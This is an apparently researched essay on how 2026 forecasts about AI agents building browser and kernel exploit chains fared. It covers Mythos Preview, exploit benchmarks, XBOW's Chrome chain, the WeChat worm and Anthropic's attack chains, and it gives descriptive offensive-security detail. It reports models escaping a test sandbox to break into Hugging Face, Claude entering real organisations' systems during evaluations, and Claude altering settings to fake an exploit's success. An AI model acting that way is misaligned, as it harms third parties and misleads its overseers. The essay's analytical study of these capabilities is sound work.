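The forecast does badly on the four conditions that make a prediction about chains checkable. It has no deadline. Elsewhere in the essay, Ptacek writes that agents will drastically change exploit development "within the next few months", but that could happen without any full chains, for instance if agents produced many exploits for printers. The remark about an interesting 2026 suggests that Ptacek expected chains that year, but the essay never states that as a deadline.

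The target is vague too. Ptacek mentions browsers, phones and systems with several layers of isolation, but doesn't specify a product, a version or where the chain must end. The forecast is a little clearer about defences. It comes straight after a list of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), so a test with the sandbox removed clearly shouldn't count. But Ptacek doesn't say whether the software must be up to date or whether optional protections must be on.

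Ptacek also doesn't say how much human help the agents could have. Ptacek describes people pointing an agent at source code and typing a short request, and later imagines teenagers getting agents to produce browser chains. Both examples suggest that little expert help would be needed, but "agents will generate" could also describe a team of specialists directing agents at every stage. The difference mattered within five months, because people chose the components for XBOW's Chrome chain, so it fits the forecast only if that kind of help is allowed.

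Ptacek's confidence makes this vagueness harder to excuse. He calls the outcome "locked in" and says we are living in the last moments of uncertainty about whether agents will replace most human vulnerability research. If he was that certain, he could have named a browser and a year. His argument about neglected software is better supported than his sentence about chains, since it requires only attacks that take little effort against weakly defended targets. Carlini's scripts had already found a serious flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system, and Claude also wrote the exploit for it.

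### The dissenters Ptacek reported

Ptacek spent a week discussing the forecast with veteran researchers and reported two objections relevant to exploit chains. Ptacek put both objections in his own words and didn't name the people who raised them, so nobody else can check exactly what they predicted.

An old friend at a large vendor thought the change would be less easy than Ptacek made it sound, because layered defences would keep exploits from becoming trivial even if agents made vulnerabilities easy to find. That month's evidence fitted this view well. Claude found Firefox bugs quickly but rarely exploited them, and its success against FreeBSD came where important mitigations were missing. However, an agent could still build a nontrivial exploit unaided, such as one that costs $25,000 and takes a week of computing.

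Ptacek and this friend disagreed more about tools. The friend expected the future to belong to people who could equip agents with program analysis and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove what a program can and cannot do. Carlini's experience offers evidence for both sides. In the interview, Carlini complained that models mostly read code when they should use tools more, and that they handled debuggers clumsily, so better tools might have improved the exploit results. But Carlini also said that a new model often makes the elaborate software built around its predecessor useless or even harmful. On one science benchmark, Opus 4.5 had scored about 40 percent with the testers' software and 92 percent after Carlini discarded it.

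A science benchmark is weak evidence about sandbox escapes, and Carlini's own bug hunting relied more on tools than it sounds. The search for memory flaws depended on AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors as a program runs, and much of it used test set-ups that other people had built over years of fuzzing. Specialist tools clearly mattered, but it was uncertain whether agents would need new ones, and people who could build them, for each difficult target. Ptacek hoped the friend was right, because such tools are "the exciting part of security research".

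The other objection came from someone Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher they know. This person agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in practically everything, but saw these as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been published, and it "remains to be seen" whether agents can reproduce them.

The models' work so far was consistent with this. Carlini said that Claude's bug reports had all made sense once read, and that models had not yet produced anything like the moves of AlphaGo, the Go program that surprised human experts. In the Firefox exploit, Claude followed a standard plan, but it got around one obstacle by applying the same flaw to another feature of the engine, which surprised Ben Asher and colleagues. This shows some ability to adapt known methods, which is a much smaller step than inventing a new way to defeat a defence.

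The objection matters for chains only if they need unpublished techniques. GitHub's 2021 Android chain came from published research, so at least some chains didn't need them. But defenders read the same research and have since added barriers such as V8's sandbox. The people who know how to get past the newest defences may be selling that knowledge instead of publishing it. If so, an agent would have to rediscover the techniques by experiment, and nobody had tested whether it could.

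Ptacek accepted that this left room for people at the very top of the field, but Ptacek's own most important findings had tended to be boring. Ptacek argued that most exploit development depends on persistence, luck, ordinary programming skill and familiarity with what others have published. Both can be right, since agents could take over most exploit development while a few chains still required secrets that only people knew.

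### Published replies

On the day the essay appeared, Moore (2026), the creator of the exploit toolkit Metasploit, recommended it as a great account of a rapidly accelerating field. Others wanted more data. In the Hacker News discussion of *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the user m132 complained of speculation and extrapolation. m132 concluded from Anthropic's February announcement that in every documented case Claude had failed to analyze the code and had fallen back on searching for known patterns. This is a fair summary of two of the three cases, but not of the GIF library, where Claude had to understand the compression method.

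staticassertion, who had stressed the importance of mitigations in the January discussion of Heelan's experiment, replied directly to the sentence about chains. The user described a program confined by WebAssembly (a restricted format for running code), then by a stripped-down Linux system, then by Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. An attacker would need a way out of each. staticassertion conceded that a language model could do it, but thought it "extremely unlikely today" that one would succeed in a single attempt.

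This describes a target and its defences more precisely than Ptacek did. It is also compatible with much of Ptacek's forecast, which relied on agents trying thousands of times. But staticassertion also had doubts because Firecracker contains very few bugs, and repeated attempts can't help if there is nothing to find. The user added that language models were making strict isolation much easier to build, so the number of barriers might grow while agents learned to cross them.

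Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, answered on March 31 that most people were drawing the wrong conclusion from a real advance. He argued that a defender can break a chain by fixing one part, because the attacker needs every part to work. Developers had never had time to inspect every layer, but with agents they could do so on a regular schedule, and they could remove a weakness without first proving that it was exploitable.

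A Hacker News user, vibe42, made a similar point using the example of a chain with two bugs that are very hard to find and one of moderate difficulty between them. An ordinary model could find the middle bug and break the chain. A chain therefore lasts only until someone finds its most obvious bug and the fix reaches users. This is a good argument that chains will become less durable, but a weaker one that agents won't build them, since an attacker may need a chain for only a few days and could have an agent look for a replacement when a part stops working.

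Nyffenegger also expected attackers to have worse models. Teams that sell exploits work in secret, often on computers with no internet connection, and can't send their targets' code to an AI company. So they have to use models they can run themselves, which were months behind. Ptacek expected freely available Chinese models to match the leading ones in nine months, so defenders' advantage might last about that long. Criminals with less to hide may use AI companies' models anyway.

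On April 6, Jericho (2026), a security blogger who follows vulnerability disclosures closely, published a sceptical response, *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*. Jericho wrote that everyone should agree with Ptacek about the direction and that the real dispute was over "how fast". A couple of years earlier, Jericho had asked ChatGPT to find simple web flaws in a collection of code. Every flaw it reported was imaginary, and some were in files that did not exist.

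Jericho doubted that anyone could get Carlini's results with a few simple prompts, and thought such work required spending a lot of time preparing the AI for a particular task. This conflicts with Carlini's account of using the ordinary public model and short scripts. The old ChatGPT trial does little to settle the disagreement because it used a much earlier model.

Jericho was more persuasive about the dissenters. Jericho argued that the friend at the large vendor was wrong about vulnerabilities in general, because sandboxes and hardened memory don't protect a website from SQL injection. Penetration testers still break into companies every day with old methods. But Jericho thought the friend was probably right about the most difficult memory-corruption exploits, and largely agreed with the researcher who had pointed to undocumented technique. The day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview,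 Jericho still considered it an open question whether AI could produce the zero-days that sell for a million dollars or more.

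## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview tests the forecasts

On April 7, 2026, eight days after Ptacek predicted that agents would soon produce full chains, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had written one for a browser. The exploit combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software first. Most specialists therefore had to judge the model by Anthropic's account and, starting in May, by tests that each covered one part of a chain.

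### What Anthropic reported

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found bugs in several browsers and built the first exploit for each without help. Staff then worked with the model to make the exploits more serious. In one case they added a sandbox escape and an operating system exploit, so that when anyone visited a web page, the attacker could write to the kernel of that person's computer.

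That is a full chain, but people helped build it, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how. They write elsewhere that the model got from the JavaScript engine through a browser's sandbox autonomously, so people may have been needed only for the kernel stage. They also don't make clear whether the four-bug exploit and the page that reached the kernel are the same work.

Anthropic did not name the browser or the operating system, because their makers had not yet fixed the bugs. It published a cryptographic fingerprint of each exploit and promised to release the details within 135 days of reporting the bug. The fingerprints did not reveal what the files contained, but after the release they would let anyone confirm that Anthropic had held the same files in April.

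On Linux, the model produced nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each exploit crossed only one boundary. Mythos Preview also found many kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model also failed to exploit a flaw it had found in a hypervisor (virtual machine monitor), one of the barriers Ptacek had expected agents to cross.

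The clearest case of Mythos Preview working unaided was its attack on the FreeBSD flaw that Calif had exploited with Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic asked the model to find bugs and write exploits for them. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, it produced an attack that gave anyone on the internet full control of a FreeBSD file server. flyingpenguin called this meaningless as a demonstration of capability, and Carlini and colleagues agree that FreeBSD's missing mitigations made the target easy. But Mythos Preview exploited the flaw without the human guidance that Opus 4.6 had needed.

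Anthropic also repeated its March test on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The 181 successes are working exploits, so the figure doesn't show how many different bugs the model could exploit. The test still left out the process sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues had expected the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them to close before very long, and by their own test it narrowed sharply within 32 days of their post.

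In another exercise, Mythos Preview picked 40 promising bugs from a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit that combined two vulnerabilities took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs, so some of this was recall. Carlini and colleagues doubted that recall explained the rest, because they had seen the model write equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown bugs. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

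Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues expected mitigations that work mainly by making attacks tedious to become considerably weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expected mitigations that impose a hard barrier to remain important. Heelan's readers had argued in January over whether mitigations stop attackers or only slow them down, and on this view each side was right about some mitigations. Carlini and colleagues also thought attackers might benefit first and defenders in the long run, and they saw no reason for progress to stop at Mythos Preview. They gave no dates for these forecasts.

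### Tests of single stages

Three studies soon gave outsiders more to examine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known bugs in V8. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 known bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gave models recent security patches for Firefox and Windows. In all three, the researchers supplied the bug or a patch that revealed it.

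| Test | Main defences | What a success gave the attacker | Mythos Preview | Best Opus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | V8's usual ones, including its own sandbox | Control of the V8 process | 18 of 41 | 0 |
| ExploitGym | Off | Control of a program, V8 or the kernel | 157 of 898 | 15 |
| ExploitGym, successes repeated | On | The same | 45 of 157 | 0 |
| Firefox patches | No process sandbox | Control of the JavaScript engine's process | 8 of 18 | 2 |
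| Windows kernel patches | Windows' kernel mitigations | Full control from a low-privilege account | 8 of 21 | 0 |

None of these tests required a full chain. ExploitBench and the Firefox test cover the first stage of a browser attack, while the Windows test and ExploitGym's kernel tasks cover roughly the last stage. Each of the Windows results, which Xiao and colleagues call "full exploit chains", crosses only the boundary between an ordinary account and the kernel.

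None of the three studies covers the process sandbox, which lies between those stages. Suppose an attacker had three suitable bugs for V8 and three for the Windows kernel, and Mythos Preview exploited each at the rate in the table. If the results were independent, it would have at least one working exploit for V8 and one for the kernel about 63 percent of the time. The attacker would still need a way out of the renderer, and the kernel exploit would have to work from there, where a program has fewer rights than an ordinary account. The only evidence for that middle stage was Anthropic's own announcement.

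### How the tests worked

Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities, from running the faulty code to running the attacker's own code in the V8 process. A model had three runs per bug and 300 turns per run, with each turn consisting of some reasoning and one tool call. It could submit an attempt at any time and learn which capabilities it had demonstrated. In effect, it had a verifier for every stage, which Heelan argued is what makes repeated attempts so valuable. The verifier tested each exploit in three rounds, changing the memory layout and its secret values between them, and gave credit only if the exploit worked in all three. This defeated 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address.

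Mythos Preview gained code execution on 18 bugs this way. In a second version of the test, the software automatically prompted a model that was stuck, stopping early or running out of turns. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 bugs in that version, and Cheng and colleagues report 21 different bugs across both. None of the eight public models gained code execution in either version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained it on one bug when Lee and Brumley ran the model inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

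A real attack requires more than a success on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley did not grade whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of V8, whether it could avoid detection, or what the attacker could do afterwards. They also ran V8 as a stand-alone program. In Chrome, the same exploit would give the attacker control of a single tab, still inside the process sandbox.

In ExploitGym, the model also received an input that triggered the bug, and it had to retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI, which reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that perhaps only 60 to 70 percent of the bugs would allow code execution. If 65 percent do, Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to about 27 percent of the exploitable bugs. In 69 further cases, the model retrieved the secret through a different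 vulnerability from the one supplied. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but these cases suggest that the model could sometimes find a bug as well as exploit it.

Switching on the defences removed most of the successes. Of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits, 45 still worked, including 25 for ordinary programs, 17 for V8 and 3 for the kernel. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 successes to 21, but it beat Mythos Preview on the kernel, with 22 successes to 12 without the defences and 8 to 3 with them. Chains often end in the kernel, so an attacker might have done best with both models. Wang and colleagues also found that agents escaped V8's sandbox by known methods. This fits what the researcher told Ptacek in March, that agents would produce variations on documented themes.

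Xiao and colleagues also found that Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit from the Firefox patches in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. For the patches they studied, Mozilla typically released a fix 19 days after it appeared in the public source code, so an attacker watching the code would have had more than two weeks to use such an exploit. The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated exploitation of one of those bugs "unlikely".

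Anthropic was involved in all of this work. Its staff ran Mythos Preview on both academic benchmarks, and Lee and Brumley then checked the ExploitBench results. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had an extra file with a few lines of instructions that the other models lacked, which may have helped it. But that file is unlikely to explain a tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, and ExploitBench found a similar gap when every model had identical instructions.

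The tests also provide evidence on whether spending more on attempts can make up for a weaker model, which Heelan's experiment had left open. Lee and Brumley found that the public models usually failed because they got stuck at V8's sandbox, not because they ran out of turns. The amount of budget they had left varied widely, which Lee and Brumley took as a sign that better reasoning would help more than extra turns. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end. Heelan's sceptics were therefore right that some stages are close to impossible for a given model. But in the main ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview often passed a stage that stopped every public model, within the same 300 turns.

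### A Chrome-engine exploit with 20 hours of supervision

After Anthropic's announcement, a researcher at the security company Hacktron tested what a public model could do against Discord, a chat application that contains its own copy of Chrome. That copy was nine major versions out of date. Discord's main window had no process sandbox, so the attack needed only two bugs, one in V8 and one to escape V8's own sandbox. To reach a real user, it would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website.

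The job took a week, 1,765 requests to the models, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. Opus 4.6 did nearly all the work. The researcher ended sessions that weren't making progress and eventually stopped letting Claude choose the bug, but didn't explain how V8 works or operate the debugger. Claude guessed at facts it could have checked, forgot what it had already tried, and rarely recovered once stuck. At one point it changed the application's settings so that it could start the calculator, the traditional sign of a successful exploit, without attacking anything.

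Hacktron valued the researcher's time at about $4,000 and thought the exploit was already profitable, because Google pays $10,000 for some V8 exploits. That comparison is too generous, since Google pays only for attacks on the latest version, and by October 2025 V8's developers had fixed the bug that Claude used to escape the sandbox. The experiment is better evidence about applications that are not kept up to date, where old bugs still work.

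Xiao and colleagues paid about as much for each Windows exploit as Hacktron paid in fees, but nobody had to supervise Mythos Preview. The targets were too different for a precise comparison, and Xiao and colleagues had built their test environment in advance. Still, the lack of supervision matters because Hacktron's experiment was limited more by human time than by money. Its researcher could have bought ten times as many tokens but could not easily have found another 200 hours.

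Hacktron expected models to need less of this attention in future. It wrote that "eventually" anyone with patience and access to a model would be able to attack unpatched software. More unusually, its researcher gave a probability of about 60 percent that someone could take over Anthropic's own desktop application for a few thousand dollars "and enough babysitting". The application's process sandbox was on, so the attack would need three bugs. This forecast is more specific than Ptacek's because it includes a target and a price, but it has no deadline and no limit on human help.

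### Whose expectations changed

Seunghyun Lee, who had reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities before helping to create ExploitBench, read Mythos Preview's transcripts one by one. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee concluded that it worked like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. Lee and Brumley also report that experienced exploit researchers had privately expected the model to make much less progress on some bugs than it did.

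One of them was Lee's own. Public exploits for a 2023 V8 bug worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of one of those exploits had discussed a more reliable plan but "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan "cleanly and flawlessly", Lee wrote, although nothing about the plan was public.

This is the best evidence from the period on the objection that agents might not reproduce the many techniques that have never been published, because here an agent reproduced one. But Lee and the other expert had already thought of the plan and rejected it because it would be hard to execute, so the model may have succeeded through persistence rather than greater insight. It is also a single case, and the agent was given the bug. A second case involves a 2024 bug with no public exploit. Lee said human researchers had failed for over a year to reproduce it,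 and Mythos Preview succeeded.

David Brumley, the benchmark's other creator, compared the model to a well-trained exploitation specialist in a post for Bugcrowd. He considered it better at attacking V8 than most security researchers would be, but "not yet at the level of the very best human experts". Bugcrowd sells training environments to AI companies, so it benefits if they want their models to get better at exploitation. The post also overstated GPT-5.5's results, saying that it escaped V8's sandbox for about half of the bugs. In the main test that Lee and Brumley published, it did so for two bugs.

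Mathias Payer, who studies software security, went further than either. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, written in April, Payer argued that agents can turn a crash into a full chain by improving an exploit step by step, and that this makes tedious mitigations "useless". Payer expected exploits to become a cheap commodity, which would destroy the market for them, and thought agents favoured attackers for the time being. In Payer's four-step process, one agent collects suspected bugs, others reach and trigger them, and a last one gets past the mitigations. This explains well how agents could exploit one bug, but not how they would find a second bug that leads out of a sandbox. "Useless" was also too strong, since ordinary mitigations stopped 112 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits in the later ExploitGym results.

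Cloudflare, which tried Mythos Preview on its own software through Anthropic's programme, reported that the model could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. It said other leading models had found many of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned well about them, but stopped after describing a bug and explaining why it mattered. Cloudflare's account supports the view that joining bugs was the new ability, though bugs in a company's own services may not be separated by barriers like a browser's sandboxes.

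### The practitioners who remained doubtful

Mark Dowd, one of the best-known exploit developers and head of the offensive security company Vigilant Labs, discussed the subject on a podcast on April 24. According to the notes to Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026), Dowd thinks "Mark Dowd in a box" isn't quite the threat that AI hype suggests. This is compatible with Brumley's judgement, since a model can match a trained specialist without matching Dowd. Vigilant Labs works in the market that Payer expected to collapse, so Dowd knows unusually well what full chains cost and has a reason to hope they stay expensive.

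Other doubts were about the model's ability to find bugs. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools had. The model had reported one minor vulnerability in curl and four false alarms. But other AI tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find.

AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had advertised, which some people took to mean that Mythos Preview was not exceptional. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE had tested only whether the models could reason about exploits, not whether they could build them. AISLE itself accepted that building them might require a model like Mythos Preview. Its results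 therefore weaken Anthropic's claims about discovering vulnerabilities but provide little evidence about building exploit chains.

Several early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also thought the models still needed direction, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), published on May 14. The article suggested that progress might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people could direct the models and check their work. This is consistent with the tests, where Xiao and colleagues could leave the model alone because they had chosen the bug and built a verifier. A company looking for weaknesses in its own systems has to decide what is worth attacking and which results matter.

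By May 20, a month and a half after the announcement, the alarm had faded somewhat. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider response had been overblown. The lack of a wave of attacks was weak evidence about the model's ability, because Anthropic had withheld the model from almost everyone who might have used it in an attack.

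### How large the jump was

On June 11, the research group Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation in some form, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

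The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show a difference.

Epoch AI was less sure about bug finding. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models to the companies and developers in its programme, so part of the increase could have come from more searching rather than better searching. Epoch AI thought the practical gain came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs were serious. A model that can exploit a bug can prove the bug is real, which makes its reports quicker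 to check.

An index can't show whether a model can build a full chain. Epoch AI's index includes web attacks, hacking exercises and attacks on simulated networks, whose difficulty differs from that of escaping a browser. The seven-month figure does help in judging forecasts made before April. Extending the earlier trend would have put this level of skill around November 2026, so a forecaster who was surprised in April could have reasoned well from the evidence available at the time.

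The rate of progress was also hard to estimate. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. AISI describes its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The "chains" in its simulations, like those in the October 2025 essay, are steps of a network intrusion, not browser exploits.

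### When others would have such models

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic made the most checkable forecast of these months, with a deadline that Anthropic's March forecast about the narrowing gap lacked. On May 22, they wrote that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available "in the next 6-12 months", or between November 22, 2026 and May 22, 2027. They expected exploit development to need dramatically less expertise as a result.

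Its other terms are less precise. Cheng and colleagues didn't say whether a model counts as widely available if its maker blocks security work. Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 with its safeguards off, by arrangement with OpenAI. When they used the same instructions with the usual safeguards on, OpenAI's filters blocked every attempt at an exploit. A model could therefore be on sale to everyone without letting everyone develop exploits. "Mythos-level" is easier to test, because anyone can run ExploitBench on a public model and see whether it reaches code execution on about 18 of the 41 bugs.

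Anthropic was also partly forecasting its own behaviour, since it could decide when to release such a model. Its estimate of what competitors would do was more informative, and people outside the company soon came to similar conclusions. On June 26, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from hostile actors. People can download open-weight models and run them themselves, so the makers can't monitor their use or cut off access. Nyffenegger had expected teams that sell exploits to depend on such models, so defenders would lose some of their lead if open-weight models caught up.

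Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, predicted in *Mythos* that human vulnerability research would become "an artisanal skillset". It quoted Ptacek's essay in support and set no date. People like Dowd would still have work, as in Ptacek's forecast, but there would be much less for the ordinary specialists whom Mythos Preview now seemed to match on V8.

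## July to December 2026: chains against current software and the human work that remained

In August 2026, XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a full chain against Chrome, and Google paid the company $250,000 for it. Anthropic had reported a browser chain in April but did not name the browser or explain what its staff had contributed. The later cases involved named products whose makers confirmed and fixed flaws. By then, few people still doubted that models could build parts of a chain, and the debate was mostly about how much work people still had to do.

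### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer's best-known AI attack, which was not a browser chain, several OpenAI models used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts the attack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. The models were taking a cybersecurity test with their safeguards off, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Willison's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the attack lasted five days and went through several systems before the agents copied the target data.

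The agents moved between servers, partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face runs code and models that strangers upload, so it has far more places to attack than the process sandbox around a Chrome renderer. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about browser chains, but it is relevant to two earlier forecasts. In January, Heelan had been unsure how well agents would do inside a live network, and these agents operated in one for days. The UK's NCSC had judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027. This attack was automated from start to finish, but whether it was advanced is debatable.

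Thomas Ptacek had predicted in March that agents would soon build full chains. On July 22, in a remark that Willison republished, Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025 could do "this kind of sandbox escape" and hack into most networks if someone built penetration-testing software around it. He thought the attack surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

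Anyone could test this, because the open-weight models of 2025 are still available to download. Until someone does, it is an expert's guess, with some evidence on each side. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which suggests that breaking into many networks doesn't require a leading model. But OpenAI's models also needed a zero-day to get out, and most of the models that Forescout tested in early 2025 had failed to exploit even tiny practice programs.

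Willison drew almost the opposite lesson from the attack, that the best models, without safeguards, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". That is too strong a conclusion from one target with so many ways in, and Chrome was a harder test.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

Dolan-Gavitt reports that XBOW built its chain between Sunday, August 2, and Friday, August 7. It combined three zero-days, one in V8, one in Chrome's handling of animated images and one in Chrome's crash handler. Together they let an attacker escape V8's own sandbox and then the process sandbox, and run code on the computer. The victim only had to load a web page. XBOW demonstrated the chain on Chrome's Beta version, and the chain did not extend to the kernel. Google accepted it as a full chain and gave it the first $250,000 award under the rules it had introduced in April.

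XBOW divided the work into parallel campaigns instead of asking one agent for a finished exploit. Each campaign had a narrower goal: searching broadly for bugs, attacking V8's memory, escaping each of the two sandboxes, or joining the parts. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the stages. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

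The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) adds that the agents wrote first drafts of the exploit and that one researcher, Dolan-Gavitt, built the awarded chain with them. If only one person worked on it, the chain took less than 1 percent of the 24 to 36 person-months that XBOW estimates for a chain before language models. That comparison leaves out a lot of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months, so by August its staff had had months to learn how to direct the agents.

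API charges for the six days were about $40,000, less than a sixth of the reward. This excludes salaries and the cost of the earlier chain, so it indicates what another chain might cost a team that already knows how to build one, and a newcomer would probably pay more.

XBOW also prepared backup routes and built the stages so that it could replace one without rebuilding the others. It needed this flexibility when it turned out that Google already knew about one of its bugs. Spare bugs help when a model can't exploit the first one it tries, and also because a bug can lose its value after the exploit works.

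The published account doesn't show whether the agents could have succeeded without the researchers. XBOW chose to split the work, which may have been necessary or just faster. Choosing what to join also requires a good understanding of every stage, and a person who does this well may spare the agents many fruitless attempts. To measure that contribution, XBOW would have to give the same model the same six days and budget without human direction.

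### A worm that spread through WeChat calls

On September 8, the security company Calif demonstrated a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes how it spread between phones through calls on WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China uses. The worm took over the victim's WeChat account while the phone was still ringing, then used the account to call the next person. In the demonstration, it spread from an Android phone to an iPhone, then to another Android phone. The caller had to be on the victim's friend list, but an attacker could get around this by first taking over a friend's account.

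Calif says AI "can already do most of the work" on such a worm, and that its own team judged what to target and how to test it safely. It also says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months.

According to Calif's timeline, its AI found the bug sometime in July, and its engineers became aware of it on July 23. They reported it to Tencent, WeChat's owner, the next day. WeChat then banned the team's accounts until July 29. The Android exploit was ready on July 30, the iPhone exploit on August 2 and the finished worm on August 11. Calif's figure of about two days for finding the bug and writing the first exploit therefore seems to leave out the ban.

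WeWorm is less than a full chain. It used the same memory corruption bug on every phone it reached, and it gave the attacker control of the WeChat account, not the phone. Calif says other bugs it has reported could extend the attack to the whole device, but the demonstration did not go beyond the app.

Calif needed people for safe testing because it did not want to release a worm among more than a billion users. A criminal might not take that precaution, and would then need even less human work than Calif did. Calif also warns that a laboratory accident, or someone who obtains a half-finished version, could set off an outbreak.

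In Calif's forecast, AI is giving "less skilled actors" abilities that only well-funded groups used to have. WeWorm is weak evidence for this because Calif's staff are highly skilled and chose an app where a single bug could spread far. Calif still expected defenders who pay attention to have the advantage, since AI also lets them find and fix bugs quickly. Calif sells security research, so it benefits if people believe both claims.

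According to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, Tencent confirmed the flaw and said that it had fixed it and had no reason to think any users had been affected. Tencent published no advisory, and Calif would say only that Tencent had blocked the exploit, not whether it had fixed the flaw.

### Anthropic's five attacks

On October 27, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five "attack chains" that an unreleased research model had built over the previous months. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) compared the chains' effects and fix dates.

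| Target | What the attacker could do | What the attack required | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Run code outside the browser's sandbox | A visit to a web page | October 20 |
| Safari | Read data from other sites where the victim was logged in | A visit to a web page | June 29 |
| Android | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
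| Windows | Crash a server over the network, repeatedly | A server that accepts a newer type of web connection | April |
| Linux | Take full control of a server over the network | A server that accepts a certain type of network connection | October 15 |

The model built five chains against major platforms, but only the Chrome and Linux attacks let the attacker run code. The Safari attack didn't give the attacker control of the computer, though it could still be very damaging because a malicious site could read the victim's email or bank account. The Windows attack only stopped a server from working.

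The Chrome attack is a full chain by the definition Google uses for its reward. It combined four flaws, one more than XBOW's. The first two let the attacker get through V8 and its sandbox and take control of the renderer. The third revealed the memory layout of the browser's privileged process, and the fourth let the attacker run code outside the process sandbox. On an ordinary Mac, the exploit opened the Calculator app within seconds of the page loading.

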